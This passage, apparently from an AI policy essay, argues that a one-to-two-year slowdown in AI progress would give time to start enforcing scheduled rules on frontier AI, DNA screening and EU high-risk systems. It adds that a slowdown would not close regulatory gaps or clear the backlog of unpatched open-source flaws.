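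A slowdown of a year or two could help even without new decisions. Counting from Amodei's September essay, it would end between autumn 2027 and autumn 2028. New York's frontier law takes effect in January 2027, the American DNA-screening rules take full effect that October, and the EU's postponed high-risk rules follow in December 2027 and August 2028. A slowdown would let institutions start enforcing these rules while models are weaker than they would otherwise be.

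It wouldn't close the gaps in those rules or provide people to do the work. DNA suppliers that serve only private customers would still be free to skip screening. At three patches a day, open-source maintainers would need more than four years to fix the roughly 4,500 flaws that Anthropic had reported but not yet seen patched by November, even with no new reports from Anthropic. Paying more people to help would shorten that time at any pace of AI progress.
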